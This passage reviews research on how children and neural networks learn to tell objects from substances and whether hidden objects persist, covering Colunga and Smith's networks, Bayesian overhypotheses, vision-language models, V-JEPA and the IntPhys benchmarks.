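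These results count against Quine's strongest claim, because Japanese-speaking children treated complex solids as objects without having learned a grammar that marks nouns as count or mass. But they support the more moderate claim that language influences how children classify ambiguous cases, such as a lump of wax or clay. In such cases, children plausibly rely on how the people around them talk.

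The two groups differ in more than language, so grammar may not be the whole cause. The result also doesn't show that Japanese-speaking children can't see the lump as an individual. As Carey points out, eight-month-olds kept track of solid objects shaped like piles of sand, a very simple shape. A child could count two lumps of wax and still think that a new word for one of them probably means wax.

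| Finding | Quine's claim that grammar creates the distinction | A weaker claim that language adjusts it |
|---|---|---|
| Infants expect two dolls rather than one | Strong evidence against | Says little either way |
| Two-year-olds extend names differently for solids and nonsolids | Evidence against | Says little either way |
| Children learning English and Japanese differ on simple solids but not on complex ones | Evidence against | Evidence for |

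### Whether the distinctions are innate

If grammar doesn't create these distinctions, they could be innate, or children could learn them from experience with objects and substances. Infants have a lot of experience with liquids. Alissa Ferry, who worked on the experiments with water and sand, mentions meals, baths and nine months in amniotic fluid (Medical Xpress, 2016). An infant who has a bath every other day has had about 75 baths by the age of five months. Hespos and colleagues proposed that infants' expectations about water come from experience outside the laboratory.

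Sand is more interesting, because five-month-olds have seldom seen any. Ferry thinks that their success with sand and glass balls points to a naive understanding of the physics of nonsolids. Someone could turn this into an argument for innateness:

1. Five-month-olds have correct expectations about sand and glass balls.
2. They have had almost no experience of either.
3. These expectations are therefore innate.

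The conclusion doesn't follow, because infants could have learned what they needed from water. Before each test they watched the sand or the balls shift in a tilted cup, much as bathwater shifts in a tub. An infant who had learned that things with shifting surfaces also run through holes would have made the right prediction about sand the first time they saw it. The infant would need an inductive bias to give movement more weight than colour or graininess. That bias could be innate, but it would be much less than innate knowledge of substances.

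Researchers could test this by finding out which expectation comes first. If infants learn from liquids, they should have correct expectations about water before sand. If both expectations come from one innate principle, they should appear at about the same time, as long as the tests are equally easy. When Hespos and vanMarle reviewed the evidence, the youngest infants to show knowledge of objects were two months old, and the youngest to show knowledge of substances were five months old. This difference may only reflect the ages that researchers had tested. Three-month-olds have since noticed changes in the amount of sand, but they could do that without knowing how sand behaves.

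The evidence for learning is stronger for identifying substances by their material. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* reports that the material bias appears later than the shape bias and is easier to disrupt. In one study, children extended a name to the same nonsolid material when its colour also matched. Other researchers found no such bias when only the material matched. The result also varied with the practice items, whether the substance was in one piece or several, and the child's choices on earlier trials.

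Two-year-olds can reason about materials if someone makes it clear that the question is about material. After hearing that a ball is "made of sponge", two- and three-year-olds pick a sponge doll rather than a plastic ball as the other thing made of sponge. By four, children can use either object or material categories, depending on the question. In an experiment by Kalish and Gelman, children who heard that a plastic bowl is used for "chafing" thought that a glass bowl was also used for it. When they heard that the plastic bowl would dissolve in acid, they thought a plastic hairbrush would dissolve too.

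Food is probably the best place to look for an innate tendency to classify things by material, because eating the wrong substance can kill an animal. When an experimenter shows three- and four-year-olds a wishbone-shaped piece of pink wax and calls it something to eat, the children expect other pink wax to taste like it, whatever its shape. If the experimenter calls it a toy, they go by shape. Adult rhesus monkeys also go by colour when choosing food and by shape when judging tools.

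Shutts, Condry and colleagues (2009), in *Core knowledge and its limits*, found nothing like this in human infants. Eight-month-olds noticed and remembered the colour and texture of foods, but gave them no more weight than other features when categorising foods. They also generalised in the same way about foods and tools. One of the researchers was Spelke, a proponent of core knowledge. Children seem to discover that material matters for food some time between eight months and three years, when they have many meals to learn from. Maturation could also explain the change, but there is no particular reason to prefer that explanation. The monkey results don't favour it, because the monkeys were adults who had already eaten several kinds of food.

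In a 2025 brain imaging study, Paulun, Kanwisher and colleagues reported that the adult brain responds separately to things and to stuff. This suggests that the physical distinction is important to the adult brain, but the separate responses could be a result of decades of experience with both. For example, people who can read have an area of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, and writing is too recent for humans to have evolved an area for it. Only studies of infants could show whether the brain distinguishes things from stuff before it can learn to do so.

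## How networks learn the object-substance distinction from nouns

Two-year-olds could have learned the shape bias for solids and the material bias for nonsolids from the nouns they already know, but only if those nouns group solids by shape and nonsolids by material. *Early noun vocabularies* (Samuelson and Smith, 1999) checked whether they do.

The researchers took 312 nouns from a checklist of words that young children commonly say. They asked adults to think of examples of each noun and judge whether the examples were solid or nonsolid, and whether they were alike in shape, colour or material. Other adults judged whether each noun was count, mass or both. A noun was classified as solid or shape-based, for instance, only if 85% of the adults agreed.

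Solid things, count nouns and shape-based categories mostly went together, as in "ball". Nonsolid things, mass nouns and material-based categories also tended to go together, but there were far fewer of them. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* reports that by 30 months children can say on average 197 names for solids and only 14 for nonsolids, of which 12 are foods or drinks. But "soap" names a solid by its material, "bubble" names a nonsolid by its shape, and both shape and material matter for "crayon".

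Colunga and Smith (2005), in *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds*, compared 149 early English names for objects and substances with 167 Japanese ones:

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Names for solids that are shape-based | 88% | 96% |
| Shape-based names that refer to solids | 93% | 95% |
| Names for nonsolids that are material-based | 84% | 90% |
| Material-based names that refer to nonsolids | 51% | 46% |

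The pattern is strong in both languages, except that about half of the material-based names refer to things that are not clearly nonsolid.

### From "ball" to solid things in general

*The emergence of abstract ideas* (Colunga and Smith, 2003) describes three steps by which a child learns how to extend names to new things. The child first associates "ball" with particular balls, and then works out that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. Finally, the child generalises over these categories and concludes that solid things are named by shape, whatever the shape. Such a conclusion about how categories are organised is called an overhypothesis. The child needs it to use a new name for a plumbing joint, because knowing that "ball" refers to round things doesn't help with an unfamiliar shape.

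Samuelson had tried to teach a network and very young children a shape bias for solids and a material bias for nonsolids. Both the network and the children learned only the shape bias, so it was unclear whether a simple network could reach the third step for solids and nonsolids at once.

Colunga and Smith's network has one unit for each word. It represents an item's shape as a pattern of 12 ones and zeros, and its material as another pattern. Two more units indicate whether the item is solid or nonsolid. The word units connect to these perceptual units only through a hidden layer. The network learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time.

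Each time the network receives the word "ball", the unit for "solid" is on and the shape pattern is the same, but the material pattern is random. The word therefore becomes associated with the shape and not with any one material. For a word like "juice", the material pattern stays the same and the shape varies.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained ten networks on an idealised vocabulary of ten shape-based names for solids and ten material-based names for nonsolids, presenting each word 100 times. They then tested each network on new items without words. On each trial, the network received one item, a second with the same shape but a different material, and a third with the same material but a different shape. The researchers recorded the hidden layer's activity for each item and measured how far apart the patterns were.

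Let *d*<sub>s</sub> be the distance between the new item's pattern and that of its shape match, *d*<sub>m</sub> the distance to the material match, and *D* the largest distance found in the simulations. The similarity of two items is *D* minus their distance, so the probability of choosing the shape match is

*P*(shape) = (*D* − *d*<sub>s</sub>) / [(*D* − *d*<sub>s</sub>) + (*D* − *d*<sub>m</sub>)]

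For example, if *D* is 10, *d*<sub>s</sub> is 2 and *d*<sub>m</sub> is 6, the probability is 8/(8 + 4), or about 0.67.

Each network had 160 such trials. Before training, the networks favoured neither match. After training, eight of the ten favoured shape for solids and material for nonsolids, while the other two each had only one of these biases. The results were nearly identical when the researchers added random patterns for size and location, so that only a quarter of the input was relevant.

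The networks had therefore learned something about shape in general, not just about the shapes they had seen. But the new shapes were random patterns over the same 12 units as the old ones, so training had probably adjusted the connections from every unit. Marcus had pointed out that broad generalisation in networks may depend on training that covers the whole range of possible inputs. These networks generalised to new combinations of familiar features, which is less than Marcus required of a network that tracks hidden objects.

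### Predictions about children

Real vocabularies are less regular, so in a second experiment the researchers used 24 words with the same proportions and exceptions as early English nouns. They also gave solids a wider range of shapes than nonsolids, because a splatter of oatmeal can't have sharp corners. All ten networks developed both biases.

Unexpectedly, these networks favoured material for nonsolids even before training. The nonsolids all had similar shapes, so they differed mostly in material. This suggested that children who know few nouns should also seem to have a material bias, but only when nonsolids are in their usual rounded shapes.

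Colunga and Smith tested 12 children aged 18 to 28 months with nonsolid materials such as shaving cream mixed with sand. When the material was shaped into a mound or a smear, the children chose the material match more often than chance. When it was shaped into a squared U or a circle with a slice missing, they had no reliable preference. A toddler who extends a name from one blob to another of the same material may therefore have no general expectation about how nonsolids are named.

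The researchers also noticed that early nouns almost never cover both solid and nonsolid things. For example, water is called "ice" when it is solid. The only exception in the early English list was "egg". If children learn this regularity, they should avoid using one name for both.

When the researchers presented the networks with a solid item and marked its shape match as nonsolid, the networks no longer favoured shape. The researchers then showed 12 children aged 30 to 36 months a hard object and named it. When the shape match was made of something like shaving cream, the children chose the material match more often than chance. This agrees with the prediction, although the children reversed their preference for shape while the networks only lost it.

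Another 18 children of the same age saw and heard a name for a nonsolid instead. They always had the option of choosing a nonsolid of the same shape but a different material:

| The other option, of the same material | Networks | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsolid | Favoured material (60%) | No preference |
| Solid, in a simple shape | No preference | No preference |
| Solid, in an angular shape | Favoured shape (68%) | Favoured shape |

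The predictions about nonsolids have weaker support than the one about solids. The children had no material bias even when everything was nonsolid, so their lack of preference in the second row isn't evidence that solidity affected their choices. The third row is better evidence, but there the material match differed from the original in both solidity and type of shape.

### English and Japanese networks

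Colunga and Smith trained networks on vocabularies modelled on English and Japanese. They wanted to see whether the nouns alone could explain why English-speaking two-year-olds extend names for simply shaped solids by shape, while Japanese-speaking ones have no clear preference:

| Training vocabulary | Complex solids | Simple solids | Nonsolids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Shape | No reliable preference | Material |
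| English | Shape | Material | Material |
| English, with count and mass grammar | Shape | Shape | Material |

The Japanese networks matched Japanese-speaking children, but the first English networks got simple solids wrong. The researchers then added two units, one for count nouns and one for mass nouns, and used them in training but not in the test. In English, 95% of the shape-based names for solids are count nouns. The grammar therefore linked simple solids with complex ones, and nine of the ten new networks extended names for both kinds of solid by shape.

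This fits the weaker version of Quine's claim, in which grammar only adjusts the distinction. But the researchers added the grammar only after the first English networks had failed, so the match with children is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They do make a new prediction, that English speakers should rely more on whether something changes shape when touched, and Japanese speakers more on whether its shape looks constructed.

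### Learning that categories come in kinds

A Bayesian learner reaches similar conclusions by starting with a probability for each hypothesis and revising those probabilities as evidence arrives. A hierarchical Bayesian learner does this at several levels at once, so it can draw conclusions about "ball" and about names for solids from the same examples. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) used such models to learn two types of overhypothesis. One type, which includes the shape bias, is about how much a feature varies within a category. The other is about how categories group into kinds, such as objects and substances.

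A simplified, invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a child knows 40 nouns for solids, 36 of them shape-based, and ten nouns for nonsolids, eight of them material-based. To avoid being too confident on little evidence, the learner adds one imaginary noun on each side, one that fits the pattern and one that doesn't. Its expectations for the next noun are then:

Solid, shape-based: (36 + 1)/(40 + 2) = 37/42 ≈ 0.88

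Nonsolid, material-based: (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 9/12 = 0.75

The second expectation is lower partly because it is based on fewer nouns. It is also less certain, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 versus 0.05 for solids. This could help explain why children's material bias is more fragile than their shape bias.

So far the learner has simply assumed that solids and nonsolids are separate kinds. To find out whether they are, it can compare how well one kind and two kinds account for the same nouns. Suppose the exceptions follow the opposite pattern, so that 38 of the 50 nouns are shape-based and 12 are material-based. If every rate of shape-based nouns is equally likely at the start, the probability of a particular sequence of *n* nouns, *k* of them shape-based, is

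*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

If solids and nonsolids are one kind, the probability of the nouns is 38! × 12!/51!, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. If they are separate kinds, it is (36! × 4!/41!) × (2! × 8!/11!), or about 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 3,300 times higher.

Dividing the nouns by an irrelevant property, such as size, wouldn't help. If 19 of the 25 nouns in each group were shape-based, this pattern would be only about 0.3 times as probable with two kinds of noun as with one. The learner therefore has a reason to divide nouns by solidity but not by size.

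The Bayesian learner represents the two kinds explicitly, whereas in Colunga and Smith's network the distinction exists only in how solidity changes the similarity of other patterns. Both would extend names for solids by shape and names for nonsolids by material, so the usual tests can't easily show which one children resemble more. Both also start out sensitive to shape, material and solidity. Kemp and colleagues say that some overhypotheses must be innate as well, while Colunga and Smith's networks start with no preference about when to use each property.

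### Whether a bias is a concept

Psychologists have long disagreed about what these naming biases show. In 1992 Soja, Carey and Spelke, in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, replied to a commentary by Landau, Jones and Smith about how the kind of thing a word names relates to the perceptual properties people use to extend it. The objection to treating the biases as concepts can be put like this:

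1. To have the concept of an object, a learner must be able to treat a cup as one individual, distinct from another cup just like it.
2. A learner can attend to the shapes of solid things without being able to do this.
3. Tests with new nouns measure only attention to shape and material.
4. Passing these tests therefore does not show that a learner has the concept.

The argument is particularly strong for the networks because they receive one item at a time. Like the networks that Marcus criticised, they cannot represent two identical cups as two, whereas five-month-olds can apparently tell one doll from two.

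Colunga and Smith concede much of this. They say their work does not explain the concepts of object and substance, and that children's naming may "have little to do with their understanding of what is countable". The concepts might instead come from infants' understanding of number, since infants can track cohesive things before they learn words.

Colunga and Smith reply that "object" and "substance" may just be summary terms for a large set of associations, which in adults would include what things are for and how people make them. In an experiment by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell, adults saw an irregular blob and then several exact copies of it. The copies led them to think that the shape was important and to treat the blob as an object. Colunga and Smith suggest that the adults may have learned to associate exact copies with manufacturing.

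That could be right, but their simulations don't include such associations. The reply would be more convincing if a network trained on more properties could also learn to count cups but not water. The simulations explain how children could learn to use a distinction in naming, but not how they come to think of things as individuals.

Another objection is that the researchers wanted to know how a learner comes to treat solids and nonsolids differently, but they used the solidity units to tell the network which was which. They answer that infants can perceive solidity before learning words, and that they wanted to explain only how nouns connect solidity with shape and material. The experiments in which five-month-olds distinguished water from resin support this answer, but it doesn't explain how infants learn to perceive solidity, or whether they need to learn it at all. A choice between solid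 and nonsolid also can't represent difficult cases such as playdough, which the adults who judged the Japanese nouns could not clearly classify.

### Whether the nouns come first

Colunga and Smith point to evidence against the possibility that the regularity in early nouns arises because children already care about shape and so learn shape-based nouns first. Vocabularies of under 25 nouns show little sign of the regularity, and children don't show a shape bias until they know a considerable number of nouns. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* also cites studies in which teaching children certain nouns helped produce a shape bias, and others in which children with unusual vocabularies attended to material or colour. The training studies are the best evidence, because the researchers changed the children's vocabulary and observed the effect.

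Yucatec Mayan seems to be a counterexample. Its nouns work like English mass nouns, so a candle is "one long thin" piece of wax, and adult speakers tend to classify solid objects by material. Yet children aged seven to nine classify them by shape. Children may have an innate shape bias that takes years to overcome. Colunga and Smith suggest instead that people use the word for wax mostly when talking about candles, so children hear it with things of one shape. Recordings of what Yucatec-speaking children hear could help decide between these explanations.

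The material bias is harder to explain by vocabulary, since children hear few names for nonsolids. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* describes an experiment with 14 children, aged 20.5 months on average, and their caregivers. Each pair played for about two minutes with three unfamiliar solids and for another two with three nonsolids, including icing and dyed mayonnaise. Caregivers named each solid 2.98 times on average and each nonsolid 1.67 times. They named each solid 1.07 times while the child was looking at and handling it, compared with 0.36 times for each nonsolid.

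The experiment found no link between this well-timed naming and how children extended the names. This is weak evidence against the noun-based account, because the experiment included few children and a bias could take months of naming to develop.

Other recordings also suggest that children get little practice with nonsolids. In videos of meals at home, observers noted 24,685 items in view, of which only 22 were examples of the 14 nonsolids that children typically learn to name. The observers may have ignored many nonsolids because they didn't think of them as things to name, and caregivers may do the same.

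### Names and shapes in vision-language models

Vision-language models, neural networks trained on images and text, learn from far more words than the networks of 2005 did. Researchers can give these models much the same naming tests they give children.

*The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with simple shapes. In one task, a model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube. On average, the models relied on shape more than colour. In the naming tasks, this bias was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions. With descriptions, the models tended to favour whichever property came first.

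In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used more varied pictures. They gave invented names to 90 things, from chairs to objects that don't exist, and altered the pictures in up to 20 steps. Five models and 30 people rated from 1 to 7 whether the original name still applied. Both the models and the people were more sensitive to changes in shape, such as missing parts, than to changes in texture. But after ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average ratings were below 3, while most models' ratings were between 4 and 6.

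Part of this difference may come from a tendency to agree. Qwen2-VL, one of the models, rated 30% of the pairs a 6 when Tür and colleagues showed it pairs of completely different things. The five models were also fairly small or old by 2026, so newer ones might be more selective.

Neither experiment tested the object-substance distinction. A model that extended every name by shape, including names for sand and custard, would have shown the same shape bias. A better test would adapt the experiment with the plumbing joint and the sawdust, using video to show which things hold their shape and which pour. The leading models could probably do the task, because *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that they can easily describe an item's shape and texture separately. If a model then extended names for solids by shape and names for nonsolids by material, it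 would have the same pair of biases as the networks of 2005, even though no researcher had labelled the items as solid or nonsolid.

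## Whether networks trained on video learn that hidden objects persist

The network built by Munakata and colleagues had separate input units for the ball and the barrier. Ordinary video contains only coloured pixels, with nothing to mark where a cup ends and the table begins. Unless its designers identify the objects for it, a network that learns from video must therefore find them before it can learn what happens to them out of sight.

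### Systems that start with objects

Smith and six colleagues, including Spelke, took the second approach in 2019 with a system called ADEPT. It converts each video frame into a rough list of objects and their positions. A physics simulator moves these objects forward in time, and the system gives the next frame a high surprise score if it is improbable given where the objects should be. An object that goes behind a screen stays on the list, so ADEPT keeps track of hidden objects by design, as Xie and Alanwar point out in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026). ADEPT shows what a system could do if it started with something like core knowledge, but not whether a system could learn this knowledge.

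PLATO, a network that Piloto, Weinstein, Battaglia and Botvinick published in 2022, took as input video and masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object. It encoded each object separately and learned to predict how these codes would change. Piloto and colleagues compared it with a version that encoded the whole scene as a single code. PLATO's prediction error was reliably higher for impossible events than for possible ones, but the other version's was not. They concluded that learning physical concepts depended on representing objects separately.

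PLATO learned how objects behave, but it didn't have to learn which pixels make up an object. The comparison covered only a few network designs, so a different one might succeed without separate codes for each object.

### How V-JEPA learns and how researchers measure its surprise

V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta, learns by filling in missing parts of videos, without receiving masks of objects. Some other networks predict the missing pixels, but many details are impossible to predict, such as the exact pattern of leaves moving in the wind. V-JEPA instead predicts a representation of the missing part, a set of numbers that another part of the network computes from the missing pixels. It can learn representations that leave out the unpredictable details.

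Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the training. The network takes a clip of about three seconds and removes large blocks of it. An encoder, *f*, represents what is left, and a predictor, *p*, uses this to predict the representation of the missing blocks. A second encoder, *g*, sees the full clip and provides the correct answer. Training reduces the error

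‖*p*(*f*(visible part)) − *g*(missing part)‖₁

The bars mean that we subtract one set of numbers from the other and add up the sizes of the differences. For example, if the prediction is (0.5, 0.2) and the correct answer is (0.4, 0.5), the error is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The weights of *g* are a running average of the weights of *f*, which helps prevent the two encoders from reducing the error to zero by representing every video the same way.

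To test the network, researchers freeze its weights and have it predict the next frames of a video from the previous ones. They calculate the error in the same way and call it surprise. They average the surprise over each video in a pair and classify the one with the higher average as impossible. Random guessing would be right half the time. V-JEPA is not trained on this task, and its training videos show people cooking, playing sport and handling things.

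Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test videos:

| Benchmark | Videos | V-JEPA's accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Simulated | 98% | 95–99% |
| GRASP | Simulated | 66% | 64–68% |
| InfLevel-lab | Filmed | 62% | 60–63% |

Some pairs may contain differences that give the answer away, so the researchers also tested 20 untrained networks with random weights. They compared these with five copies of a smaller V-JEPA that had learned only from instructional videos:

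| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
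| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't change direction unprompted | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

All of these gains are statistically significant. On GRASP, there was no significant gain for solidity, collisions or the expectation that objects keep their colour. On InfLevel-lab, there was none for solidity or gravity, but those two tests were unfair because they depend on an earlier scene that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA can take in only a few seconds of video at a time.

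### The claim that core knowledge is unnecessary

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can come to understand intuitive physics through a general way of learning, without hardwired core knowledge. Their argument is roughly this:

1. V-JEPA starts with no knowledge of objects.
2. After training on ordinary video, it has a higher prediction error for impossible events than for possible ones.
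3. A system with this pattern of errors understands the physical principles that the impossible events break.
4. Understanding those principles therefore does not require innate knowledge of objects.

The first premise is reasonable. V-JEPA has what Elman would call innate architecture, but nothing in it is specific to objects. The researchers chose which parts of the video to hide during training, and their choice could have built in some knowledge. However, hiding small patches at random instead reduced accuracy on IntPhys by only about five percentage points.

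The network didn't need much variety in its video either. A version that learned from 128 hours of instructional video was right more than 70% of the time on every property in IntPhys. A newborn who is awake for eight hours a day sees that much in 16 days. But training always used the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network must have gone through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, while an infant sees each event once.

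The second premise holds for only some of the principles in Spelke's core knowledge. V-JEPA learned something about continuity, but it showed no significant gain for solidity or for collisions, which involve contact. None of these benchmarks tested cohesion directly. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the network's frame rate. A defender of core knowledge could answer that infants seem to understand solidity by 2.5 months, so the network lacks something that core knowledge is supposed to explain.

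The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose separately for each property how many earlier frames the network could use, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that infants in experiments get no such help. When they used the same number of frames for every property, V-JEPA did somewhat worse but still better than chance.

The third premise is the most doubtful. In some IntPhys videos an object vanishes in plain view, and noticing that requires no idea of hidden objects. When Garrido and colleagues had the largest V-JEPA judge single videos for object permanence, its error rate was 8% for visible events and 28% for events behind a screen. People's error rates were 18% and 30%. It is a little suspicious that a network did better than adults at recognising that objects don't vanish, and harder tests have since reversed the result.

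### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a more difficult benchmark of 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, shadows and backgrounds. Something is out of view in every scene, sometimes because the camera moves away, and usually for longer than in older benchmarks.

Each scene has four videos. In one, a silver ball rolls into a brick obstacle and bounces off. In another, the ball passes straight through the obstacle. The other two videos show the same two movements with no obstacle, so going straight is possible and changing direction is impossible. A network can't succeed by treating one movement as strange, because each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another.

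Three people rated how plausible each video was, and the researchers took the majority view. For the models, they reported the best of several runs with different settings:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, a later version trained on more video | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, which predicts video for robots and other machines | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
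| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The main set has 506 pairs, so a network that guessed would usually score within about four points of 50%. V-JEPA 2 scored slightly outside that range, but it had about a dozen chances to do so, which makes such a score more likely to occur by luck.

This result shows that whatever V-JEPA learned does not carry over to more realistic scenes. V-JEPA may still have learned something about hidden objects but fail to keep them in memory. It handles clips of three or four seconds, and Bordes and colleagues mention memory as a likely cause. But V-JEPA also did badly on scenes with a still camera, which the older benchmarks use too. A version of IntPhys 2 with very short disappearances would help to separate a lack of memory from a lack of understanding.

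### Multimodal language models

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a multimodal language model, which takes images or video as well as text and answers in words. The training text of such models includes many descriptions of objects, so they can state that a hidden ball still exists. Researchers wanted to know whether they can also recognise a violation of this principle when shown one.

Garrido and colleagues showed pairs of videos to Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked which video was impossible. Both did little better than untrained networks. Qwen2-VL often gave each answer a probability of about one half. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not choose in 10–15% of cases, and the researchers counted these cases as errors.

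Bordes and colleagues asked models about one video at a time. GPT-4o scored 53.8% overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6% overall and 64.4% on the simplest scenes. The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question, and could change between videos that looked identical to people. Most models did worse when they received more frames. We would expect the opposite if they were following the object through the scene.

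All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models could do by late 2026. The tests also measure several abilities at once. A model that represents hidden objects well could still fail because it received too few frames to show the ball disappearing, or because it misinterpreted the question.

### Training on what children see

Instructional videos are very different from what an infant sees, because they have cuts and close-ups and the person filming has usually chosen what to show. Perhaps a network would learn more about hidden objects from videos that show a child's point of view.

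Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this with SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads at home. They trained a V-JEPA network on these recordings and compared it with other networks on IntPhys 2:

| Network | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
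| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | The same head-camera video | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional video | 54% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough for networks to learn that hidden objects persist, and that networks may also need to learn from acting on the world. Johnson's evidence about infants who handle objects also suggests that acting on objects helps learning, although it is only a correlation.

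But the benchmark was too hard to show whether the children's video helped. The last network in the table, which was right more than 70% of the time on IntPhys, scored 54% on IntPhys 2. If IntPhys 2 can't detect what that network learned, it could also miss what the other network learned from the children's recordings. Testing both on the original IntPhys would be more informative.

The recordings also contain much less than a child's full visual experience, as Su and colleagues note. The recordings begin at six months, when infants have already been passing tests with hidden objects for some time. If infants learn object permanence from what they see, they learn it mostly from experience before that age.

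### What V-JEPA 2 predicts while an object is hidden

Benchmark scores don't show whether a network represents an object while it is out of sight. The network might only compare the scene before and after the occlusion, and have a large error when the two don't match. Meltzoff and Moore raised a similar doubt about infants.

Xie and Alanwar designed a "belief probe" to test whether V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, learns that hidden objects persist. They made simple animations of a ball moving along a row. They then hid the part of the picture that the ball was about to enter, and V-JEPA 2's predictor had to fill in the representation of that part.

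The researchers also made two complete versions of the rest of the video. In one the ball continues on its way, and in the other it has vanished. The two are identical outside the hidden region. V-JEPA 2's encoder represents both versions, which gives two possible answers for the hidden region, *z*<sub>present</sub> and *z*<sub>absent</sub>. If *ẑ* is the network's prediction, the researchers calculate

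*e* = (‖*ẑ* − *z*<sub>absent</sub>‖₁ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*<sub>present</sub>‖₁) / ‖*z*<sub>present</sub> − *z*<sub>absent</sub>‖₁

The prediction is closer to the world with the ball if *e* is positive, and to the world without it if *e* is negative.

For the middle-sized version of V-JEPA 2, *e* averaged +0.014 just after the ball became hidden. Suppose the two possible answers are 1,000 units apart. The prediction was then 14 units closer to the world with the ball than to the world without it. About a quarter of a second later, *e* was −0.030, so the prediction was 30 units closer to the world without the ball. This small change was enough to reverse almost every decision. The prediction favoured the ball in 92% of 60 scenes at first, and in none of them a quarter of a second later:

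| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 35% |
| No ball at any time, same region hidden as for the moving ball | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The smaller and larger versions also lost the moving ball within 0.3 seconds. The researchers calculated that just copying the network's last view into the hidden region would favour a stationary ball about 97% of the time. V-JEPA 2's predictor does worse than this baseline, which amounts to predicting that nothing has changed.

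"Lost" may be too strong, because a trace of the ball remains. If there had never been a ball, *e* would have been −0.094 at a quarter of a second, well below −0.030. But the trace is usually too weak to affect which world the prediction is closer to. It resembles the weak, graded representations in Munakata's account of infants.

The encoder still has information about the hidden ball. Xie and Alanwar trained a simple classifier to detect the ball in the encoder's representations, and it was right every time. When a box closed over the ball and carried it away, a classifier could tell from the box alone whether a ball was inside, with at least 91% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. Yet when they applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed, it found a ball in only 2% of scenes. The encoder has an advantage because it processes a whole window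 of video at once, including the frames that show the ball going into the box, so it doesn't have to remember the ball from one window to the next.

V-JEPA 2's training may be part of the problem. A missing block stays missing in every frame of the clip, so the network can often fill it in from whatever is next to it at the same moment. That works much better for a patch of wall than for a hidden ball. In one version of the test, the researchers also hid about 90% of the surroundings, as in V-JEPA 2's training. The middle-sized network then kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. Xie and Alanwar treat their explanation as a hypothesis, and the different results for the three sizes are a good reason for caution.

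### Teaching the network about containers

A ball in a closed box should move with the box, much as the chicks' imprinted object moved with the screen that covered it. When the box opened, V-JEPA 2's predictor favoured the ball in at most 17% of scenes. Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on animations in which balls enter boxes that later open. Afterwards, it favoured the ball in every scene, even after almost three seconds. It still predicted an empty box when no ball had gone in.

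The same training raised V-JEPA 2's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. It would be natural to conclude that the network did better because it had learned that hidden objects persist. To check, the researchers trained it on similar animations without the practice at predicting what was inside the boxes:

| Extra training | Favours a ball that went into the box | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 17% | 84.2% |
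| Practice with containers | 100% | 93.3% |
| Moving objects, no practice with containers | At most 30% | 94.3% |
| Objects that never move | At most 30% | 93.8% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | At most 30% | 88.7% |

The network could improve on IntPhys without learning about containers. Even training it on animations in which objects constantly teleport raised its score, perhaps because the animations made it more familiar with simple computer graphics.

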